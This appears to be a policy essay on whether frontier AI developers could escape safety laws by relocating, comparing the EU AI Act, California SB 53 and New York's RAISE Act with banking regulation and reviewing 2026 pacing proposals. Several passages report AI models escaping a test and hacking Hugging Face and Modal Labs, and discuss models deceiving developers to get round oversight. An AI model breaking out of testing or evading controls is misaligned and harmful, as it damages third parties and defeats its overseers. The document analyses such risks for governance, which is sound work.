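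A more expensive rule could change this. If a new model earned $1 billion a month and a rule delayed it by three months, avoiding that delay would bring in 15 times the cost of moving. But moving would help only if the rule depended on where the company worked, since a rule on sales would delay the model anyway. Developers' behaviour under today's laws, which cost little to comply with, is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a strict law tied to location.

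An existing data centre is almost impossible to move, because it depends on buildings and a grid connection that took years to arrange. A company can build a new one wherever there is enough power. A trained model is just a set of files, which the company can copy to another country within hours.

The largest cost of escaping a safety rule would usually be the loss of customers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that the US and the EU together account for more than half of global AI spending.

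### What the laws attach to

A developer can't escape the EU AI Act by moving, because it is a market-access rule. *Article 2* covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act applies whether or not the company charges for its AI, as the law firm White & Case (2024) points out. It also covers foreign companies if people use the output of their AI systems in the EU. For example, it would apply to a Canadian firm that ran its software in Toronto to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon.

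The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The Act therefore covers a developer with researchers in Manhattan even if it has no customers there. It also covers a developer in San Francisco once New York businesses can use its model. Large developers must file a statement with the state every two years and share the cost of running the scheme.

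The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used, or intends to use, to train a model. No clause exempts a company that moves to Texas.

California's SB 53 may be easier to challenge because it lacks the clause in New York's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the clause could help New York's law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can interfere with interstate trade. A court might refuse to enforce SB 53 against a company with no connection to California, but having customers there would probably be enough of a connection. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states.

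A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to follow most of California's SB 53 if it kept its customers in the state. The move might matter more for the reports that SB 53 requires on models a company uses only internally, since those models have no customers linking them to California.

### The Brussels effect

A large market's rules can also change what companies do elsewhere. Companies that sell in the EU often find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012.

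Bradford set five conditions for the Brussels effect, in which companies follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and the will to set stricter rules than others. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and companies must find it hard to make separate versions for different markets. Capital can leave easily, which helps explain why banking rules are more exposed to undercutting. For example, a bank can book a loan in another country, but a company can't move its European consumers there.

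Siegmann and Anderljung divide a company's response into two decisions, first whether to stay in the EU and then whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. Imagine a company that sells hiring software worldwide and earns $20 million a year in Europe. New EU rules cost it $2 million a year, so it stays. Selling a version without the safeguards elsewhere would save it $1 million a year, but maintaining a second version would cost $3 million, so it sells the European version everywhere. If a second version cost only $300,000, the company would sell the one without the safeguards outside Europe.

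"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 paper by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, examined the AI Act while it was still a draft. It expected a Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, for parts of the Act, especially for high-risk products that large American companies sell in many countries, such as medical devices. It considered this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The estimates it cited put the extra cost of developing a high-risk system at 6% to 10%, or 17% at most. It said developers of general-purpose models might also comply worldwide if the rules forced them to make fundamental changes to those models.

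The forecast included warnings that companies might delay or avoid launching products in the EU and that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act, although California might copy parts of it.

### How the forecast has held up

The main prediction is still untested, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

For general-purpose models, there are some signs of European influence. In 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's duties for these models. It then wrote to Governor Newsom, urging California to treat companies that had signed the code as complying with the state's own rules. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI wrote that the code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering.

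Siegmann and Anderljung, like Smuha, had predicted that companies already following EU rules would lobby other governments to match them. But OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid a second set of duties, and California didn't grant its request. SB 53 allows the state to accept only equivalent federal rules, and only for reporting incidents. The code and SB 53 may also be similar simply because both governments drew on the same company practices. California's legislators noted in the bill that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

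California has influenced other American states more than Brussels has. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how New York then changed its law to match SB 53 more closely. Both laws now define a catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

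The warning about delayed launches proved correct. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but not to the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, a delay Apple blamed on EU competition law. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its models that process images from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

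These cases are weak evidence about safety rules, because most of the AI Act had not yet taken effect and the disputes mainly concerned privacy and competition law. They do show that companies can quite easily withhold a feature or model from one market. The Brussels effect is therefore less likely for rules about features than for rules about how a company trains its main model, since training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive.

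### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, a threat that Abiri cites. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and two years later it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI has also warned that strict rules would help its rivals. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged the Trump administration to neutralise any benefit China might gain from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). In the letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned that California could fall behind other states or even other countries. European banks make a similar complaint about American capital rules.

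After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had by August 2026 asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations before a company can release a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

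Persuading Congress to override a state law is cheaper for a developer than moving to escape it. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that wants to override state AI laws.

No frontier developer relocated in any of these episodes. OpenAI threatened to leave the EU but stayed, while Google, Apple and Meta held back products. Palantir did leave Colorado, but it isn't a frontier developer. A developer could also open a new team or train a model abroad without giving its reasons, so safety rules may already have affected such choices without anyone saying so publicly.

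### Which financial precedent does AI most resemble?

| | Bank capital | Company charters | Fintech | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What moves | Loans, trading and subsidiaries, rarely the headquarters | The legal home | A start-up's choice of first market | New data centres, and research teams with difficulty |
| Cost of moving | Low for a loan, high for a headquarters | Very low | Low before the firm has customers | Low for a new data centre, high for staff and customers |
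| What the law attaches to | Mostly the bank's home country, with local rules for subsidiaries | The state of incorporation | The market where the firm sells | Mostly sales and use, plus the place of development in New York |
| Who bears the harm | Taxpayers, borrowers and sometimes other countries | The company's shareholders | The firm's customers | Potentially people in any country |
| How soon failure shows | Often after years, in a crisis | Within days if investors notice, though the effects are hard to measure | Usually within months | Quickly for some misuse, perhaps not until a disaster for the worst risks |

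Company charters are the worst comparison for AI rules. Shareholders bear most of the harm from bad company law, but they can vote against a move or sell their shares. The people a dangerous AI model might hurt have no vote in the company that built it, and often none in the country that regulates it.

Fintech is a good legal comparison for AI because fintech start-ups and AI developers both mostly have to follow the rules of the places where they sell. It is a weaker comparison for harm, because a bad fintech app mostly hurts its own users, usually soon enough for a regulator to shut it down.

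Bank capital is the closest match overall, because the kind of harm matters more for safety than how the law works. Banks and AI developers both profit from risks that fall largely on other people, and a long quiet period can make a loose rule look safe. The EU and Britain softened their planned bank trading rules largely to keep their banks competitive with American ones, and many governments now have a similar motive to loosen AI rules. AI developers are unlikely to relocate, but that is only partly reassuring, because governments loosened bank rules even though banks had moved only modest amounts of business.

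The comparison with banks is imperfect in two ways. AI safety laws depend more on where a company sells than bank capital rules do, so a government can be strict without putting its own companies at a disadvantage in their home market. But when a bank fails, much of the cost usually falls on taxpayers at home, which gives regulators a strong reason to be careful. Much of the harm from an AI accident could fall abroad, and the government that sets the rules has less reason to prevent harm there.

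### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while still in testing, and that developers have had several similar incidents.

The EU's AI Act leaves a large gap. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, so it might apply to a developer that gave an unreleased coding system to its engineers in Dublin. If only its engineers in San Francisco used the system, the Act probably wouldn't apply unless the system's output was used in the EU. A developer could keep a system away from its EU staff far more cheaply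 than it could move the company.

California's and New York's rules cover developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from this use. Their safety plans must also address the possibility that a model gets around human oversight.

Their definition of an incident is narrow, however. Suppose a model broke into another company's computers without human supervision and caused $10 million of damage but hurt nobody. The developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law also wouldn't apply to an unreleased model if all the work on it and all the servers running it were outside the state.

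### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models can apply to a Chinese company that does this, even if it charges nothing. But regulators would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or revenue in Europe, and they can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

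A developer can also avoid the American laws by staying below their thresholds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. New York's original version also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) puts the cost threshold for those models at $5 million of computing. MultiState notes that the final version left distilled models out. The opening findings of SB 53 suggest that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

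Strict rules could also make customers switch models. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes American companies warning about AI's dangers while cheaper Chinese models with public weights erode their commercial lead. These companies' proposals need careful examination, since a costly rule might protect them from smaller competitors. But Chinese competition could also undermine a good rule. If safety tests made American models more expensive, some customers would download a Chinese one, and no developer would have to relocate. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, demand is then more elastic, which weakens the Brussels effect.

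Escaping a safety rule by moving matters less for the most dangerous AI abilities if only the largest developers have them. It matters more as other companies catch up, because freely downloadable models will then be able to do more harm.

### New data centres

A company that doubles its computing capacity every year will have half of next year's capacity in data centres it hasn't yet opened, and three-quarters of the following year's. It can therefore easily locate most of its future computing power elsewhere, even though its existing buildings are hard to move.

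For now, moving gives developers little chance to escape safety laws. The EU Act applies to a model sold in Europe whether the developer trained it in Texas or Abu Dhabi, and SB 53 doesn't mention where the computers are. Of the three laws, only New York's can apply because of where a model runs, and it would still cover a developer that avoided the state's data centres if New Yorkers used its model. The US government also controls exports of advanced chips, which limits where companies can build.

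A future law might require a government licence for the largest training runs. If it covered only domestic data centres, a developer could train abroad and copy the finished model home. Countries that wanted the investment would then have a reason to offer lighter rules, and competition over AI would look more like competition over where banks book their loans.

### Harm from models sold elsewhere

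Market-access rules work best when a product harms the people who buy it. Suppose France required strict tests of any model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, and every developer selling in France complied. A model sold only in countries without such tests could still help someone make a virus that spread to France. The French rule would not prevent that harm, even if no developer had moved.

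## What could stop countries from undercutting each other on AI safety?

Cañón Salazar and colleagues suggest three ways to limit undercutting among financial centres: global standards, a growth objective that ranks strictly below stability, and attractions other than light rules. Aviation and shipping regulators use a fourth, closing their markets to countries that fall short of a shared standard.

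### A common minimum standard

In an AI version of the Basel accords, governments would agree on a minimum standard, such as a set of tests that every frontier AI developer must run before releasing a model. Each government would write the standard into its own law, and a committee would publish reviews of how well each had done this. Any country could set stricter rules, but none could attract developers by dropping the tests.

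Basel mostly kept countries from going below the headline capital ratios, but did much less to stop them from delaying or softening other parts. Michaud reports that countries have followed the standard least on market risk and on a related charge that covers the risk of trading partners' credit worsening. In the same magazine issue, Joerg Hessenmüller of the bank Standard Chartered says supervisors can enforce similar rules so differently that banks face quite different costs. If AI rules followed the same pattern, countries would all keep the agreed tests but compete over how closely their regulators check the results.

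The Washington think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the same problems. Countries are starting from different rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions covered the same subjects in similar terms but differed on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces, while the EU and South Korea use a number. A reviewer would struggle to tell whether two written descriptions cover the same models.

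The strongest objection to uniform rules is that they prevent useful experiments and can spread one mistake everywhere. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so in a few years someone can compare the results. In banking, for example, more than 100 countries adopted the 1988 Basel accord, whose crude risk weights gave banks in all of them the same reason to prefer riskier loans.

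*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers, which would preserve room for experiment. A developer could choose to join one in return for legal protection, which it would lose if it broke the body's rules. But developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient body. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many top-rated securities later failed. A minimum set by governments seems safer because countries could still experiment with stricter rules, though any mistake in the minimum would affect them all.

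### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. National regulators would still supervise their own developers, and the organisation would audit the regulators. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

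Suppose France is certified and a neighbouring country is not. A carmaker in that country that designs its brakes with a local AI model could no longer sell cars with those brakes in France. The carmaker would then have a reason to press its government for stricter AI rules, even if the country's AI developers wanted lighter ones.

Sanctions often fail because each country would rather keep trading and leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate.

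The main precedent from finance is the Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' controls on money laundering, checking whether the rules exist and whether officials apply them. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then look harder at business from those places. Aviation has a tougher version, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from flying to America if the country's safety regulator falls short of international standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found treaties were much more likely to achieve their aims when they had a trade component.

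Border officials can easily tell which country an aircraft comes from, but not which AI model helped to design a brake. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to timber, where certified and uncertified wood look alike, so auditors have to trace it through the whole supply chain. They think marking digital files could help, but a company could still download an uncertified model and run it privately without telling anyone.

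The bigger objection is that the threat of an import ban is weakest against the countries that matter most. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American AI and many of the products made with it, and few governments would do that. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding it, which could work well with countries that need the group's markets more than the group needs theirs.

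### Ranking growth below safety

A legislature can tell a regulator to promote growth only where doing so doesn't weaken safety. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has had a mandate of this kind since 2023. Cañón Salazar and colleagues suggest that such a regulator should also track numerical indicators of stability, which would make it harder to neglect its main objective. An AI regulator could track serious incidents, for example, or the share of new models that outside experts had tested.

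The British evidence is not very encouraging, because the PRA has eased several rules since it received its secondary growth mandate. It may have judged correctly that banks would stay safe, but nobody can be sure until the next crisis. Banks also seem to like the mandate. In the magazine issue with Michaud's article, Hessenmüller and Denise Bauer-Weiler of UBS both say the EU could learn from it, because they want supervisors to think more about growth. Adding a secondary growth objective probably loosens the rules of a regulator that previously cared only about safety. But ranking safety above growth could tighten rules in a place like Singapore, whose financial regulator already has a duty to develop the industry.

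Of the plans proposed for AI in 2026, the one from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest. Under his plan, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That test doesn't mention economic benefits, although officials might still weigh them when deciding which risks were acceptable.

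A mandate to rank growth below safety binds only the regulator, and regulators did little of the recent loosening of AI rules. Such a mandate would not have stopped the EU's lawmakers from delaying the AI Act, Colorado's legislature from replacing its own law, or President Trump from cancelling the American reporting requirements.

### Competing on skills, infrastructure and courts

A company that stays in a city for its engineers or its courts is unlikely to leave over one rule, so the government has less reason to loosen that rule. In the Bank of England model, the more growth-focused of the two regulators sets stricter rules on average when fewer banks are mobile, although the effect on its stricter rival is unclear.

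This remedy has the strongest evidence from finance. Foreign bank lending grew much faster in countries that protected creditors well, and Delaware's courts seem to have attracted more large companies than Nevada's lenient laws. American AI companies have chosen Singapore over Hong Kong mainly for reasons other than regulation.

Governments already compete for AI companies in this way, and IFP wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States. Amodei describes similar competition among companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, but it is plausible, because AI researchers are scarce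 and many of them worry about safety.

Good universities and courts can keep companies from leaving, but they don't remove a government's fear of falling behind rivals abroad. California has as many attractions for AI companies as anywhere, yet its governor mentioned the industry's presence in the state when he vetoed the stricter safety bill in 2024. Countries can also offer companies too much in tax breaks and subsidies, which would replace one harmful competition with another.

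### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures a day later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which its agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

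Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's signed the letter. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

Companies could also agree among themselves. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on them to negotiate a common framework, verifiable by outsiders, for the pace of development. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, warned of antitrust problems, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The White House took a lighter approach with a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (Mascellino,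 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Three more proposals came out on 30 November. Amodei outlined an American law that would make developers assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how quickly AI advances across the industry and how soon a much stronger model could help build the next one, for which he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

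*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. The gap between that and 60 to 90 days roughly shows how much competition limits what one company will do alone. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei's proposed law may be a long way off. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

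On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. This proposal comes closest to a Basel-style standard, because every developer would face the same numerical limits.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The plan's main advantage is that both the United States and China belong to the G20. But G20 agreements have no legal force, and a statement that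 20 governments can all sign may be too vague to constrain any of them.

### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

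The charge deserves serious consideration. Testing and reporting that cost $15 million a year would take up 0.15% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 3% for one with $500 million. Amodei also wants stronger controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which developers can use to copy a rival's model cheaply. Both measures would hinder competitors that sell similar models for less.

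Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would mostly slow the leading company and give the others time to catch up. Anthropic would also have to let the government block its products. I think the charge is strongest for the measures on distillation and weakest for the waiting period. A rule can help the company that proposes it and still make the public safer, so Congress would do better to judge each measure separately.

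### Why AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio

Bank regulators could agree on a minimum capital ratio because everyone accepted roughly what it measured. A bank's capital absorbs losses on its assets, so the ratio compares protection with risk. Regulators have argued for decades about how to weight the assets, but a ratio of 6% is below an 8% minimum in any country.

AI regulators don't have a measure like this. Several laws use the amount of computing used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

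Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next piece of a word). The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pretraining loss, the figure developers usually quote, is the logarithm of perplexity.

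Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he sees serious drawbacks in using it to set limits. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

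For example, two models could both have a perplexity of 4 after pretraining, and one could then be trained for months to break into computers. That model would be far more dangerous, but the limit would apply equally to both. If every country adopted the limit, developers everywhere would have the same reason to put their effort into training after pretraining, which the limit doesn't measure.

The score also depends on the text being predicted. Pachocki's figures measure how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code, which other developers can't use to test their models. A neutral body could keep a secret set of test passages, but governments would first have to agree on who ran the body and what the passages contained.

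Anthropic has suggested other measures, including how much AI research is done by AI itself and how well people oversee AI agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings from the company's own models. Another company could define "led" differently and report a much lower figure.

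Even a perfect measure of AI ability would be less complete than a capital ratio, which measures a bank's protection against losses as well as its risk. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers wouldn't pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, but nobody has a unit for measuring that progress. A lenient government could accept weak evidence that a company had reached the milestone, much as a bank supervisor can approve an optimistic risk model, and other governments would find it hard to prove that the lenient one had cheated. Banks have also failed often enough for economists to estimate how much capital would have saved them, whereas there has been no AI catastrophe to help them estimate how much safety is enough.

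### Which remedies need the United States and China?

| Remedy | Can one country adopt it alone? | What it can't do without the United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common minimum standard | No | Cover most of the companies that build the most capable models |
| Market-access conditions | Yes, if its market is large | Prevent harm from models sold only elsewhere |
| Growth ranked below safety | Yes | Stop their governments from loosening rules |
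| Skills, infrastructure and courts | Yes | Reduce their fear of each other |
| Limits on the pace of AI | Yes, but its companies may fall behind | Slow the leading developers |

Smaller countries can therefore do much to resist undercutting at home, but they can't set the pace of AI development. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with, according to Mowshowitz. The first Basel accord similarly began with a deal between the United States and Britain.

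The United States and China would find it much harder to reach an agreement than the United States and Britain did in 1987. New York and London could shut foreign banks out of markets those banks depended on, but neither the United States nor China could easily do that to the other. Access to advanced chips is the closest equivalent, but it works as an incentive only if China can earn it. Trager and colleagues would let certified countries buy chips. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, which would give China less to gain.

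Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an international body verifying a treaty needs very different things from chip-based monitoring than a national regulator does. A national regulator can demand a company's records and punish it for lying. A treaty inspector may face a government that is helping the company hide a training run, and that government will worry that the inspector is there to steal its secrets. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small first step that requires neither country to slow down or let inspectors in.
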